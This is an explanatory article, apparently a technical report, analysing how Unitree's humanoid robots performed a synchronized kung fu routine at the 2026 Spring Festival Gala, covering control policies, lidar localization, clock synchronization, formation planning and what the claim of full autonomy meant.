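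Luo and colleagues dealt with the problem through scale, training one policy on 700 hours of motion capture with 128 graphics processors for a week. Their largest network has 42 million adjustable numbers, compared with roughly 250,000 in the default network in Unitree's published training code, which Lei and colleagues use. In simulation, the largest network failed on 0.4 percent of clips showing kinds of movement absent from training, and the smallest failed on 2 percent.

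Wang and colleagues first trained a separate policy for each movement, then trained a single larger network to copy them all. The larger network controlled the simulated robot, and at every step it learned from the action that the policy for that movement would have taken. This gave it practice in recovering from its own mistakes, which training only on perfect performances would not have provided. The researchers then froze the larger network and trained a small second network to correct its output under realistic motor limits.

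This second stage raised success on the extreme movements only from 95.2 to 95.6 percent in simulation, but on the real robot the acrobatic moves consistently failed without it. A high score in simulation is therefore weak evidence that a robot can perform a move on stage.

The table shows what each group achieved on a real G1.

| Work | Training material | Policy | Results on a real G1 |
|---|---|---|---|
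| Xie and colleagues | Video of kung fu and dance | One per movement | 15 moves, including a jump kick, a 360-degree spin and Tai Chi |
| Liao and colleagues | LAFAN1 and short clips | One per recording | 29 demanding clips from LAFAN1, including two cartwheels in a row |
| Luo and colleagues | 700 hours of motion capture | One for all | 123 of 124 movements completed |
| Wang and colleagues | LAFAN1 and about 60 extreme movements | One for all, copied from specialists | 143 of 157 attempts succeeded, across 24 extreme movements |
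| Lei and colleagues | 197 videos of martial artists | Tracking and getting up in one policy | Back on its feet about 0.7 seconds after a fall |
| Amadio and Mingo Hoffman | 11,151 motion-capture clips | One for all | Walking, crouching, dancing and lifting a 1.5-kilogram box |

The success rates are not comparable, because some groups chose much harder movements than others. Lei and colleagues tested Luo and colleagues' policy on seven martial arts movements in simulation. It succeeded on five of six attempts at a long Tai Chi sequence but none at a backflip, a hand-supported flip or a combination of high kicks and sweeps. Lei and colleagues' own method succeeded on every attempt at all seven movements. The comparison favours their method because they trained it on those movements and Luo and colleagues had not trained theirs on them. Still, it shows that a policy with a 99 percent success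 rate on ordinary movement can fail completely at the kind of movement the gala robots performed.

### What Unitree has disclosed

Unitree has said it picked its few dozen moves from about a hundred candidates. It also said it fine-tuned a pre-trained model of whole-body movement for the show, and that this model lets a robot come to a stable stop between moves.

A robot that has just landed a flip is still moving, and a policy trained only on the flip may have no practice in standing still afterwards. If the robot can come to a stable stop, the choreographer can reorder the moves, or leave a gap for a child to get into position, without retraining the whole routine.

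Unitree has given no details of the reward, the network or the recordings, so the reference movements may have come from motion capture, video or an animator. Motion capture is a reasonable guess, because Unitree itself retargeted the LAFAN1 motion capture dataset. Noetix Robotics, another company at the gala, disclosed more about its method. It recorded children of different ages with motion capture, retargeted their movements to its small robot Bumi, and then used reinforcement learning, according to the Global Times article *从春晚机器人展望未来智能生活* (陈, 杨 and 马, 2026).

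*OmniXtreme* is the closest published match to Unitree's description. It also has a pre-trained model for many movements and a second round of training for the real robot, and its movements include flips, breakdancing and martial arts. A joint laboratory of Unitree and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence did the research and unveiled it on 6 March 2026, less than three weeks after the gala, according to Beijing Daily's *Capable of Thomas Flares and Dozens of 'Dynamic Movements'* (2026). Unitree's engineers probably knew about the work while preparing the show, but this doesn't establish that the gala robots ran *OmniXtreme*.

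The published version would not have been reliable enough for the gala. It landed 53 of 55 flips (96.4 percent). At that rate, 24 robots doing one flip each would all land it only about 41 percent of the time, assuming their failures were independent. Each robot would have to land 99.8 percent of its flips for a 95 percent chance that all 24 succeed. The gala team had an easier problem in one respect, because it could tune the policy for one fixed routine on one stage. Two months of rehearsal with more than 20 robots would also have exposed failures that rarely appear in 157 laboratory attempts.

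### Staffs, swords and nunchucks

A policy trained with empty hands would struggle with a staff because the staff changes how the arm responds. A hypothetical staff 1.5 metres long and weighing 400 grams, turned about its middle, would resist rotation nearly 18 times as strongly as the wrist motor's own moving parts do after gearing. With the stiffness and damping that Amadio and Mingo Hoffman use, an empty wrist settles at its target without overshooting, but a wrist holding the staff would swing past the target and wobble.

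A Unitree technician told 陈 and colleagues that the company simulated the physics of the weapons and trained the robots with them by large-scale reinforcement learning. This let the policy practise with the extra weight and swing of each weapon. The technician said the hard part was sensing the state of the weapon and any outside disturbance in real time, and adapting to them.

The robot may not need a camera to sense a staff pulling on its wrist. The pull makes the joint lag behind its target, and a control policy with a short memory could learn to recognize that lag. This is an inference from the published work, since Unitree has not explained how the sensing works. Nunchucks would be the hardest test, because no motor controls the free stick and a small error in one swing changes the next.

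Lei and colleagues' collection of recordings includes 111 clips of people with sabres or swords and 90 of people with staffs, but the robot trajectories they release contain only the position of the pelvis and the angles of the joints. A robot could use them to copy the body movements of a staff form without learning to control the staff.

Robots also need specific training to handle forces on their hands. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman trained two policies in the same way, except that they applied random forces to the robot's hands while training one of them. They then hung weights from the real robot's outstretched hand. With four kilograms, the elbow moved 15.5 degrees out of position under the ordinary policy and 6.6 degrees under the one with extra training, which could also hold six kilograms. Both policies followed movements about equally well with empty hands, so ordinary tracking tests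 would not have revealed the difference.

### Where the policies fail

Motion-tracking policies are reliable only in conditions similar to those in their training. The usual measure of a floor's grip is the friction coefficient, which is the largest sideways push a foot can give before it slips, divided by the force pressing it down. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman train on coefficients from 0.3 to 1.2. Wet or dusty glass can fall below that range, so the non-slip shoes at the gala helped the robots keep their grip as well as protecting the stage.

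No policy can prevent every slip. On a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.3, a robot running at 4 metres per second needs a turning radius of at least 5.4 metres to avoid slipping, compared with 1.6 metres on a floor with a coefficient of 1.

Amadio and Mingo Hoffman tested their robot on soft ground by putting it on a mattress, which it had never encountered in training. It could squat and move its arms with both feet planted, but they concluded that it would need special training to walk stably on it.

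Sideways shoves in training are usually small. In the same study, they change the robot's speed by up to half a metre per second in each horizontal direction. If a 35-kilogram child ran into a standing G1 of the same weight at 2 metres per second and the two moved on together, the robot's speed would change by 1 metre per second, twice that limit. The robot might stay up, though a fall is more likely during a kick, when only one foot is on the floor.

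A robot's estimate of its own movement can also become inaccurate. Liao and colleagues traced occasional failures to software built on the assumption that the robot touches the ground only where expected, usually with its feet. When the robot gets up from the floor, its knees, elbows or back may touch the ground too, and the estimate drifts.

How a robot behaves in unfamiliar conditions affects the safety of people nearby. Liao and colleagues report that policies trained by reinforcement learning often behave erratically when the robot has fallen or something blocks it. They also built a different kind of controller that learned from recordings of trained policies. It mostly stayed still in these situations, so an operator could safely put the robot back on its feet.

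Lei and colleagues made falling part of the training by dropping limp simulated robots to the floor in random poses and starting some attempts from there. They deducted extra points until the robot's shoulders were back at the right height. The policy needed about 16,000 rounds of training instead of 2,500, but it learned to get up from its front, back or side, or with its limbs twisted, and then resume the routine. Recovering from random poses is a harder test than recovering from the planned fall in WuBOT's drunken boxing. Lei and colleagues caution that getting up so fast increases motor wear and the danger to people nearby.

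## How 24 robots kept their places and moved together

A control policy can land a flip without measuring where on the stage the robot lands. Landing 20 centimetres off its mark hardly matters when a robot performs alone, but in a group, a few such errors in a row could put it in the path of a child or another robot's staff. Each robot therefore needs a good estimate of its own position. The robots also have to throw the same punch at the same moment. Unitree's May 2026 prospectus puts the number of humanoids in WuBOT at 25, which matches Wang Xingxing's figure of 24 G1s plus the H2 with the sword.

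### How a robot loses its place

A robot can estimate how far it has moved using only its internal sensors, which is called proprioception. While a foot is planted on the floor, the leg's joint angles give the trunk's position relative to that foot. A gyroscope measures how fast the body turns, and an accelerometer measures changes in its speed. The robot combines these measurements into a running estimate of its movement, called odometry. Each new estimate starts from the last one, so small errors add up and the estimate drifts.

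An error in heading puts a robot further off course the further it runs. If its estimate of its heading is off by 1 degree, it ends a 10-metre run 10 × sin 1°, or about 17 centimetres, to one side of its mark. Two neighbours that are each off by 1 degree in opposite directions end up about 35 centimetres closer together or further apart than planned.

In a flip, no foot touches the floor, so the robot can't use its leg joints to measure its movement across the stage. It keeps its horizontal speed in the air, so any error in its estimate of that speed at take-off adds to the position error throughout the flight. An error of 0.1 metres per second grows to 13 centimetres over the 1.3-second flight of a two-metre launch. If a foot then skids on landing, odometry that assumes a still foot misses the slide. The problem is worse in the airflare, because the robot stands on its hands. Liao and colleagues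 had the same problem when their robots got up from the floor.

Wang said in Cheng's interview that each robot may drift slightly during intense movements, and that Unitree developed its positioning technology to bring the robots back to fixed places.

### Matching laser measurements to the stage

Lidar can correct drift because it measures the robot's position against fixed surfaces. In the usual procedure, which Lenovo documents for its own robot, the software builds a map of the space, finds the robot's position on it, and plans a path to a target.

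To find the position, the software looks for the shift and rotation that best lay the lidar's measurements over the map. In a common method, it makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ |R·pᵢ + t − mᵢ|²

Here pᵢ is a point measured by the lidar, mᵢ is the nearest point on the map, R is a rotation and t is a shift. The software pairs up the points, solves for R and t, and repeats both steps until R and t barely change. R then gives the robot's heading and t its position. The method may settle on the wrong answer unless it starts with a guess close to the truth, so the software uses odometry to supply one.

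Tao (2026), in *Unitree showcases 49 humanoid robots performing synchronized martial arts demo*, reports that Unitree had to cope with frequent changes to the stage layout, performers who blocked the lidar's view, and interference from props. A lidar in the head of a 1.3-metre robot sits at about the height of the children and the other robots, so the most dependable surfaces to navigate by were probably higher up, on the walls and rigging. Software can discard points far from any mapped surface, on the assumption that they belong to people or props, but it can still mistake a piece of scenery that has moved half a metre for a mapped wall. Glass also causes problems, because laser light can pass through it or reflect off it as it would off a mirror.

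A flip distorts the lidar's measurements. A lidar typically takes a tenth of a second to sweep its surroundings. At that rate, a robot turning at 280 degrees per second, as in the launched flip, would rotate 28 degrees during one sweep, and points on a wall five metres away would appear up to 2.4 metres out of place. The lidar also faces mostly floor or ceiling for part of the turn.

Software can correct each point for the robot's rotation at the instant the laser measured it. With a gyroscope that reads 1 percent too high or too low, this correction reduces the 2.4-metre error to 2.4 centimetres. According to its prospectus, Unitree already uses this correction in mass production, along with a filter that removes points belonging to the robot's own body. Both help a robot map the terrain ahead and choose where to put its feet. Unitree hasn't said whether the gala robots used the same software.

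Even an accurate position measurement is out of date by the time a robot can act on it. *Digital twin system of legged robot for mobile operation* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that data took 16 milliseconds to get from a legged robot's lidar to its localization software, and the result took another 16 to reach the motion controller. A robot moving at 4 metres per second covers 13 centimetres in those 32 milliseconds, and calculation adds to the delay. If the software records when each measurement was made, it can use odometry to work out where the robot is now.

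### Unitree's "AI fusion localization"

Unitree Robotics says its system uses AI to process proprioceptive data, fuses the result with 3D lidar data, and processes information about the surroundings hundreds of times a second. The company claims this keeps the robot from losing track of its position during aerial flips, which can happen with traditional algorithms. 勃潺 lists a "whole-body state perception model" among the G1's equipment, and the prospectus credits an "AI whole-body state model" with solving the problem of localization during violent movement.

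These descriptions fit a known approach, learned odometry. Engineers train a neural network in simulation, where the robot's true speed is known, to estimate that speed from a short history of joint and motion-sensor readings. Conventional odometry for legged robots relies on explicit rules about which foot is on the ground. A network trained on examples of skids, landings and handstands doesn't need the rule that only feet touch the floor. It is still likely to fail on kinds of contact missing from its training.

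Conventional lidar-inertial odometry, which combines a lidar with a gyroscope and an accelerometer, weights each source by its expected accuracy. For example, after a flip the odometry might typically be off by 13 centimetres and a fresh lidar match by 3. If the errors are independent, the best weights are inversely proportional to the squares of the errors, so the lidar gets 95 percent of the weight and the combined estimate is typically off by about 2.9 centimetres. In mid-flip, when the lidar match may be useless, most of the weight goes to the odometry. Unitree may do this with a standard filter or leave the weighting to a neural network, since "deeply fusing" could mean either.

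The figure of hundreds of times a second probably refers to updates of the position estimate, because few lidars complete that many full sweeps. The update rate matters when the robots run, because a robot moving at 4 metres per second covers 40 centimetres between updates at 10 updates a second, and 2 centimetres at 200.

Unitree has not published how accurate its localization is. The Hefei Institutes of Physical Science (2025) reported centimetre-level localization with a camera and lidar on Loong Pro, a 1.85-metre humanoid. That system was built for smooth travel from point to point, so the result is a poor guide to how accurately a robot can locate itself straight after a somersault.

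### Central planning and a shared clock

Unitree calls the system that times and directs the whole group "cluster control". According to Tao, a central control station sends each robot its path and sequence of movements. The robot carries them out using its own lidar and policies, monitors itself, and returns to formation if it strays.

Other groups of robots coordinate in different ways. *Integrating humanoid robots with human musicians for synchronized musical performances* describes a humanoid keyboard player and a humanoid drummer under one central controller. In *Omnibot* (2024), Ma, Liang and colleagues gave each robot in a swarm four cameras covering all directions, so that it could detect its neighbours. Dancing humanoids can also use vision to find one another and sense the terrain, according to the researcher Huang Siyuan in Huanqiu's *机器人跳群舞,有啥“基本功”* (2025), a report on a robot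 dance contest.

The analysis that Xiong translated makes a similar assumption about WuBOT. The robots landed unevenly after the opening backflip but quickly got back in step, which the analysis takes as a sign that each one checked the others' progress. A shared timetable would produce the same effect. If every robot must start its next punch at 62.0 seconds, one that lands late has a shorter pause before the punch. Unitree's description of the system doesn't mention robots watching each other.

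The timetable works only if the robots' clocks agree. Sending a "go" signal at each cue would be less reliable, because wireless delays are long and uneven. Lin and colleagues measured a delay of 30 milliseconds over Wi-Fi from a user interface to the motion controller, and 90 milliseconds from the localization software to the interface. Sending the instructions in advance with a start time is safer.

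*Multi-robot coordination*, a post on the Open Robotics forum about synchronizing industrial robots, uses the Precision Time Protocol, a standard way to set many clocks to one reference clock. The reference sends a message at time t₁, and the robot receives it at t₂ by its own clock. The robot replies at t₃, and the reply arrives at t₄ by the reference clock. The robot's clock is then ahead by:

offset = [(t₂ − t₁) − (t₄ − t₃)] / 2

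Suppose a robot's clock is 5 milliseconds fast and each message takes 2 milliseconds. If t₁ is 0, t₂ is 7. If the robot replies when its clock reads 10, the reply arrives when the reference clock reads 7. The formula gives (7 + 3) / 2 = 5, which is correct. The formula assumes that both messages take equally long. If the reply takes 6 milliseconds instead of 2, it gives 3, which is 2 milliseconds too low.

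The protocol can bring clocks to within a millionth of a second of each other, though usually over cables and with special network hardware. A stage show doesn't need that much precision. An ordinary quartz clock gains or loses perhaps 20 millionths of a second per second, or 6 milliseconds over a five-minute act, so the robots could stay fairly well synchronized even if they lost the network after setting their clocks once. Unitree hasn't disclosed which protocol or network it used.

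### Running to a new formation

The 2026 performance replaced the slow walking of 2025 with runs. Live Science reports that Unitree used a separate pre-trained model for this high-speed movement, which let the robots track target positions quickly and stably. Before the model can move a robot to its mark, a person or another system must choose the mark and the route.

The 24 G1s are nearly interchangeable, which allows a neat solution. Planning software can assign the marks so that the sum of the squared distances is as small as possible, and let all the robots start and finish together on straight lines. For any two robots, let u be the arrow from one to the other at the start and w the same arrow at the end. The angle between u and w cannot exceed 90 degrees, because otherwise swapping the two destinations would make the sum smaller. When the robots have covered a fraction s of their paths,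 the gap between them satisfies:

gap² = (1 − s)²|u|² + s²|w|² + 2s(1 − s) u·w ≥ L²/2

Here L is the smallest distance between any two marks, and u·w is zero or positive because of the limit on the angle. The robots therefore never come closer to each other than L/√2. With marks 1.5 metres apart, their centres stay at least 1.06 metres apart.

Choreography can force robots' paths to cross. A robot holding nunchucks may not be able to swap places with one holding a staff, or the director may want two lines to cross. The planner then has to make the robots cross at different times. If two robots cross at right angles at speed v, with the second reaching the crossing point Δt seconds after the first, their centres come within v·Δt/√2 of each other. At 4 metres per second and a gap of a quarter of a second, that is 71 centimetres. If the first robot runs a tenth of a second late, the distance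 falls to 42 centimetres. A G1 is 45 centimetres wide, so they would probably collide. A delay of a hundredth of a second would leave 68 centimetres.

Braking at the last moment is a poor backup because a robot running at 4 metres per second needs at least 0.8 metres to stop on a floor with a friction coefficient of 1, and at least 2.7 metres if the coefficient is 0.3. A dense group therefore needs collision-free paths before the robots start running.

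A robot can correct its drift on the way to the next mark. A textbook rule for this is:

v = v_plan + k(p_plan − p)

The robot runs at its planned velocity plus a correction, which is its distance from the planned position multiplied by a constant, k. If k is 2 per second, an error of 17 centimetres adds 0.34 metres per second. The error shrinks to about a third of its size every half second and is below one centimetre after a second and a half, which is less time than a 10-metre run takes. A robot that has fallen behind can catch up only if its planned speed is below its maximum, which is a reason to suspect that most of the runs were slower than the claimed maximum.

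Unitree hasn't published its rules for assigning marks, planning paths or correcting errors. It is also unclear whether the central station could change a path during the show, for example to steer other robots around one that had fallen.

### Tenths or thousandths of a second

Unitree's staff have given two very different figures for the precision of the timing. Lian Yingying told CGTN that the team had matched the robots to the music and the human performers to within 0.1 seconds. A Unitree technician told 陈 and colleagues that the cluster system kept dozens of robots synchronized to the millisecond through complex formation changes and difficult moves. In its press release, the company says only that it "strictly controlled" the error.

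| Timing error | Distance covered at 4 m/s | What the precision could describe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 40 cm | Robots matching the music and the children |
| 0.01 s | 4 cm | Robots' bodies matching one another |
| 0.001 s | 4 mm | Clocks and start commands |

The figures are compatible if they describe different things. Clocks and commands could plausibly agree to the millisecond. A tenth of a second is a reasonable target when half the cast are children, whose timing varies between performances.

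The technician's figure is hard to believe for the robots' bodies, which were probably in step to within hundredths of a second at best. A policy that updates 50 times a second issues a new command every 20 milliseconds, so two robots can start the same move up to 20 milliseconds apart unless the system also aligns their control cycles. A robot that rises 30 centimetres in a backflip is in the air for about half a second, and taking off 5 percent faster delays its landing by 25 milliseconds. Chinese television shows at most 50 images a second, so the uneven landings that viewers noticed in the opening backflip must have been roughly 20 milliseconds apart or more.

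None of this would have spoiled the act. Few people would notice a difference of two hundredths of a second between two punches, and a robot that lands late can make up the time in the next pause. Errors matter more when the robots are running, as the crossing example shows, but a running robot can correct its position continuously.

### Forty-nine robots at the Temple of Heaven

On 23 February 2026, a week after the gala, Unitree released a 40-second video of G1s performing punches, kicks and flips at Beijing's Temple of Heaven. A company representative told Tao that 49 robots took part, using the same cluster control platform as at the gala. EHangzhou's *A futuristic spectacle* (2026) and Ngo's *50 China's humanoid robots perform synchronized kung fu* (2026) give the number as 50, which may be rounding.

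The staff told Tao that the robots followed pre-programmed instructions without manual remote control, and that a robot that landed badly after a flip could rebalance itself. Unitree labelled the video as real footage, not AI-generated.

The video shows that the platform can handle twice as many robots as WuBOT had. In other respects, the task was easier than at the gala. The robots all made identical movements and had no children or scenery to avoid. Ordinary clocks also drift apart by less than two milliseconds in 40 seconds. Unitree could film as many takes as it liked, whereas the gala was live.

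Gadget Review's *Humanoid Robots Perform Perfectly Synchronized Lunar New Year Performance in China* reports that in another demonstration after the gala, more than 40 robots spelled out New Year greetings. This was closer to changing formation, because each robot must reach its own mark to form a character, and one half a metre out of place would be obvious.

### How much of this a factory could use

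In its prospectus, Unitree claims that the show's cluster control has a clear path to use in industrial inspection, warehouse sorting and assembly lines. It also expects the localization used for vaulting tables to help robots move through tight spaces and climb stairs. Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at a Chinese state institute for the electronics industry, told 陈 and colleagues that WuBOT was in effect a demanding test for industrial, emergency and public safety work.

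The case for industrial use is strongest for localization. Warehouses also have people who block the lidar's view and stacks of goods that move from day to day, and a robot that can track its position through a somersault should be able to do so through a bump or a stumble. Synchronized clocks would add little in factories because industrial robots already use them.

Cluster control is a different problem in a warehouse. On stage, every robot's task has a known length, so the planner can work out all the paths weeks ahead. In a warehouse, a jammed box or an urgent order can make a robot reach a crossing ten seconds late instead of a tenth of a second. The system then has to plan new paths while the robots are moving, which Unitree has not shown its system can do. Liu (2026) likewise cautions in *Has China already secured its ticket to the era of widespread robotics?* that the stage is a controlled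 environment and that an engineering gap remains.

In discussing risks and weaknesses in the prospectus, Unitree acknowledges that it has run only fairly small factory trials, and that human workers, conventional industrial robots and other automated equipment are better value in many industrial settings. The prospectus also lists a project to build a general navigation system for Unitree's robots, with reliable localization indoors and outdoors and real-time obstacle avoidance. That system was still in testing at the end of 2025, about seven weeks before the gala.

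## What "fully autonomous" meant on the night

People chose the moves and put them in order before the broadcast, although Unitree's phrase "fully autonomous" could give the impression that the robots decided for themselves how to fight. During the show, the robots controlled their own balance, corrected their positions and adjusted their grip on the weapons.

The company's wording supports this narrower meaning. In its press release, Unitree Robotics credits the "fully autonomous" performance to its localization and control algorithms, which let the robots change formation quickly and accurately. Wang Xingxing also applied the phrase to the "cluster-control technology", according to China Daily's *Humanoid robots steal show at festival gala*. Neither statement describes a robot choosing what to do next.

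### Who decided what

| Decision | Who or what made it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Which moves to perform | Unitree and the gala's directors | Before the show |
| Order and timing | The same people, with help from software | Before the show, with adjustments in rehearsal |
| Path to each mark | Central control station | Probably before the show |
| Return to the path after drifting | Each robot | During the show |
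| Balance and recovery | Each robot's control policy | During the show |
| Response to a pull on the staff | Each robot | During the show |
| Response to a child out of place | Unclear | Unclear |

Unitree's statements differ on how much of the choreography was human work. Wang said that arranging the storyline and fine-tuning the movements were among the slowest parts of the preparation. But the company claimed "end-to-end automation", including AI planning of the choreography, in a technical blog post reported by Live Science. A Unitree technician likewise told 陈 and colleagues that the system automated everything from arranging movements and designing formations to coordinating the robots live.

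Both accounts could be true. A director might ask for two facing lines at a certain beat, and software could then assign each robot a place and check that it can get there in time. Either way, the planning happened before the robots went on stage.

The robots' balance could not be scripted in advance, so each robot chose its joint commands based on what its sensors had just measured. If the gala policies updated 50 times a second, as those in the published research do, each robot issued about 15,000 sets of commands in five minutes.

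### How the robots dealt with the children

CGTN describes the clearest case of a robot responding to a person. When a student pulled on a staff that a robot was holding, the robot's compliant grip kept hold of it. The robot did not need to see the student to do this.

The analysis that Xiong translated goes further. Before one robot chopped down with its staff, it held the staff out towards a child who had just run in. The analysis interprets this as the robot measuring the distance to make the chop safe, as human stage fighters do. But a choreographer could have written the gesture into the routine to help the child find the right distance. To find out which explanation is right, someone would have to put the child half a metre out of place and see whether the robot changed its chop.

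Unitree's statement to Tao gives some reason for doubt, because it mentions performers only as obstacles to the lidar's view, not as something the robots tracked.

The robot would also have difficulty reacting in the middle of a chop. The lidar delays described earlier total about 0.13 seconds, so if the tip of the staff moved at 5 metres per second, it would travel about 65 centimetres before the robot could respond. A camera could be faster, but the simplest way to keep the children safe was to teach them when to dodge. BGR's *China's Robot Demonstration Feels Like Something From A Sci-Fi Nightmare* raises a concern about how the robots would have reacted to an accident.

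### The charge that the routine was pre-programmed

Several critics dismissed the act as pre-programmed. BGR says the robots simply acted out programmed motions, and Dao Insights' *Humanoid robots lead the show at China's Spring Festival Gala* calls the routines "tightly controlled and rehearsed". Geopolitechs argues that robots on such a stage don't need to think or adapt, because they "simply execute a predetermined trajectory".

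The critics are right about the choreography, and Unitree hardly disputes it. A week later, its staff called the Temple of Heaven routine pre-programmed. In August 2026, Wang said earlier smooth demonstrations had relied on training in advance, and that he hoped robots would generate their actions in real time in the future.

But a robot that only replayed a stored movement would soon fall over. A standing robot behaves roughly like a pencil balanced on its tip. If its centre of mass starts a small distance x₀ from the balance point and nothing corrects it, the distance after t seconds is:

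x(t) = x₀ · cosh(t / √(h/g))

Here h is the height of the centre of mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and cosh is the hyperbolic cosine, which grows almost exponentially. With h at 0.7 metres, an error of 1 centimetre grows to about 3 centimetres in half a second and 21 centimetres in one second. By then the robot's centre of mass is well beyond its feet. Real joints are slightly springy, which would slow the fall a little, but a five-minute routine of kicks and flips is impossible without constant correction.

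Geopolitechs also overstates how easy the stage was. It describes a perfectly flat, high-friction floor, but the stage was glass and its surface kept changing.

A better criticism is that rehearsal can hide how often a robot fails. Liu Shaoshan, who heads the centre for embodied intelligence (AI that acts through a physical body) at a Shenzhen robotics institute, told 陈 and colleagues that a show can raise its success rate through a controlled environment and repeated tuning. On this view, the robots did balance themselves, but they might not have managed it on a stage that nobody had prepared.

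### Remote control

Geopolitechs suggests that the gala robots were "possibly" under remote control. It offers no evidence from the show but explains why people are suspicious. In a widely shared clip, a Tesla Optimus robot made the motion of taking off a headset it wasn't wearing. Viewers guessed that the robot was copying a human operator who had taken off a virtual reality headset without disconnecting first.

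That kind of control would not work for WuBOT's acrobatics. An operator in a motion-copying suit would have to perform each flip and stay in the air as long as the robot, and the group backflip would need a couple of dozen operators. An operator using a joystick would be too slow to correct a landing, because people take about a fifth of a second to react to something they see, and a robot coming down from a two-metre rise falls about a metre in that time.

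It is harder to rule out that a person at a keyboard cued each sequence while the robots balanced themselves. Researchers have manually switched a G1 between movements this way. Unitree's account suggests that the robots followed a timetable instead. Cheng also reports that robots that drifted returned to formation "without manual intervention". These descriptions come from Unitree, but they fit how the robots moved. Someone presumably started the routine, and the staff very likely had a way to stop a robot near a child.

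### Testing the phrase against a definition

ISO 8373, the international standard for robotics vocabulary, defines autonomy as the "ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention". WuBOT meets this definition if the intended task was to perform a fixed routine and nobody cued the moves, because the robots sensed their own state and corrected their movements accordingly. They could use a central station and still meet the definition, which excludes only human intervention, but their use of it made the group more autonomous than any single robot in it.

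The word "fully" is harder to defend. In 2014, Jenay Beer, Arthur Fisk and Wendy Rogers published a well-known ten-level scale of robot autonomy, based on whether a person or the robot does the sensing, planning and acting. At the top level, the robot does all three. WuBOT fits best at the fourth level, "batch processing", where a person sets the goals and the plan and the robot carries them out. People chose WuBOT's moves and tuned the result for months, though Unitree could reply that its software did some of the planning.

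"Unassisted" would have been more accurate than "fully autonomous". It would still have conveyed most of what was impressive about the act, since two dozen robots completed it without anyone steering them.

### Live, recorded or computer-generated

Xinhua describes the gala as a live broadcast, but it included a short film, so other acts could also have been recorded in advance. Wang's movements that night suggest that WuBOT was live. Cheng describes him arriving at Unitree's base in Daxing shortly before midnight, straight from the "live recording", while the gala was still on air. Wang said that a stone had dropped from his heart when the performance ended, a relief he would be unlikely to feel that night if it had been recorded days earlier.

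The difference matters for reliability. If all 24 robots land a flip together in 41 percent of attempts, as the *OmniXtreme* results imply, five takes give a 93 percent chance of at least one take in which they all do.

A robot that succeeds in a video can still fail in a live show. In October 2026, Unitree released a video of its new H2-X humanoid jumping from a platform about 4 metres high and doing a flip. The next day, at a public kung fu demonstration in Hangzhou, the H2-X failed a side flip and lost part of a leg, according to Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026). At the gala, as Stuff (2026) points out, a single malfunction could have thrown the whole act into disarray.

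Some viewers doubted that the robots had performed at all. GoldSeek's *Was China's Kung Fu Moon-Shot Real?* quotes an anonymous post on X. The poster claimed to have seen slow, shaky robots at a similar demonstration in Shenzhen a month earlier and accused Unitree of having faked footage with computer graphics before, but gave no evidence. The article's writer found no doubters until the fifth page of Google results. Unitree maintains that the recordings are genuine, according to the Daily Dot (2026).

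There is good evidence that the performance was real. Students from the Tagou school described sparring with the robots, and researchers have published results for G1s doing flips in the lab. Unitree also described the act in its prospectus, where a false statement could have serious legal consequences.

Fake robot videos circulated in the days after the gala, but they did not show the performance. In *Fact check*, an article from the German broadcaster DW, Steinwehr (2026) examined two AI-generated videos of armed humanoids, one of which appeared in an X post with more than 1.5 million views. In one video, a rifle's magazine vanished two seconds after a robot loaded it, and another robot passed through a stack of sandbags. The user who uploaded the videos to the Chinese video site Bilibili had labelled them as AI-generated, but others reposted them as real. Steinwehr treated the gala act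 as a real, choreographed routine.

*AI Video Shared As Chinese Robots Being Trained For War* (Das, 2026) also found that a video of robots at shooting practice was AI-generated. *Viral Video of Chinese "Robot Soldier" is AI-Generated, Not Real Military Footage* (Cielito Wang) traced another to a creator who had used the video generator Seedance 2.0 and taken inspiration from the gala. Fake videos inspired by the real performance may have made people more suspicious of it.

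### Galbot's walnuts and broken glass

The Chinese start-up Galbot, which also had a robot at the gala, claimed a kind of autonomy that WuBOT lacked. Soon after the show, Goldman Sachs wrote that the robots had demonstrated major progress in hardware and whole-body control, but that their real AI abilities were still unproven. Galbot's founder, Wang He, objected in an interview with 陈 and colleagues, saying that his company's robot had made its decisions in real time and had not followed a preset program.

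The robot appeared in the gala's short film alongside the actors Shen Teng and Ma Li. It rolled two walnuts in one hand, picked up broken glass, folded clothes, put sausages on skewers and took goods from a shelf. Wang He argued that none of this could be a replay, because glass breaks differently every time, clothes never lie the same way twice, and the walnuts' centre of mass keeps shifting.

His argument is stronger for the glass than for the walnuts. Galbot trained the walnut skill by reinforcement learning in simulation and then adapted it to the real world, where a neural network makes small, rapid changes to the force and angle of the fingers. This resembles how a G1 keeps its balance, since in both cases a person has chosen the movement and the robot corrects it as it goes. To pick up broken glass, a robot also has to find each piece and decide where to grip it, which nobody can work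 out beforehand.

The film is weak evidence that the robot can do this reliably. The walnuts appear in only one or two shots, and a film crew can repeat a shot until it works. Galbot didn't tell 陈 and colleagues how many attempts the robot needed. The script also set the order of the tasks, so even if Wang He is right, the robot decided only how to do each one.

### Two robots that chose their own punches

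On 5 November 2026, Unitree founder Wang Xingxing told a forum that two of the company's robots had fought each other fully autonomously, choosing their own moves, according to Global Times' *Unitree founder explains why robot fighting is less entertaining than before* (2026). The robots used an "end-to-end world model". A world model is a neural network that learns to predict how a scene will change, and "end-to-end" means that one system handles everything from camera images to decisions.

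Each robot could draw on a dozen to about 20 actions. Ten choices in a row can produce about 62 billion sequences with 12 actions, and about 10 trillion with 20. Engineers can't rehearse them all, so the robot has to choose its next move based on what its opponent is doing. WuBOT had one sequence, which everyone on stage knew.

Wang said Unitree had achieved this in the previous one or two months. That is further evidence that the gala robots weren't choosing their moves in February, because the company probably wouldn't have presented the ability as new if they had been.

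The fights only partly achieve the real-time generation of actions that Wang had hoped for in August. The robots select and combine actions from a fixed set, although he said that, after training, they could in theory load hundreds or even thousands. He gave no figures for how often they chose well. He said the fights had become less entertaining than in 2025 because the robots now stay on their feet after heavy blows.

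## From the 2025 handkerchief dance to the robots of late 2026

A year before WuBOT, Unitree's robots walked slowly between positions on the gala stage and, according to CGTN, needed people to help them off it. In 2026 they ran and did flips, but Unitree had also switched from an adult-sized robot to a much smaller one. The races and fights held between the two galas help show how much of the improvement came from technical progress rather than the change of robot.

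### The handkerchief dance

YangBOT aired on 28 January 2025. The film director Zhang Yimou created it with Unitree and the Xinjiang Arts Institute, according to TechNode (2025). Sixteen H1 robots in floral vests danced alongside 16 people. The H1 is 1.8 metres tall and weighs 47 kilograms, according to *Behind China's humanoid robot dance* (Zhao, 2025).

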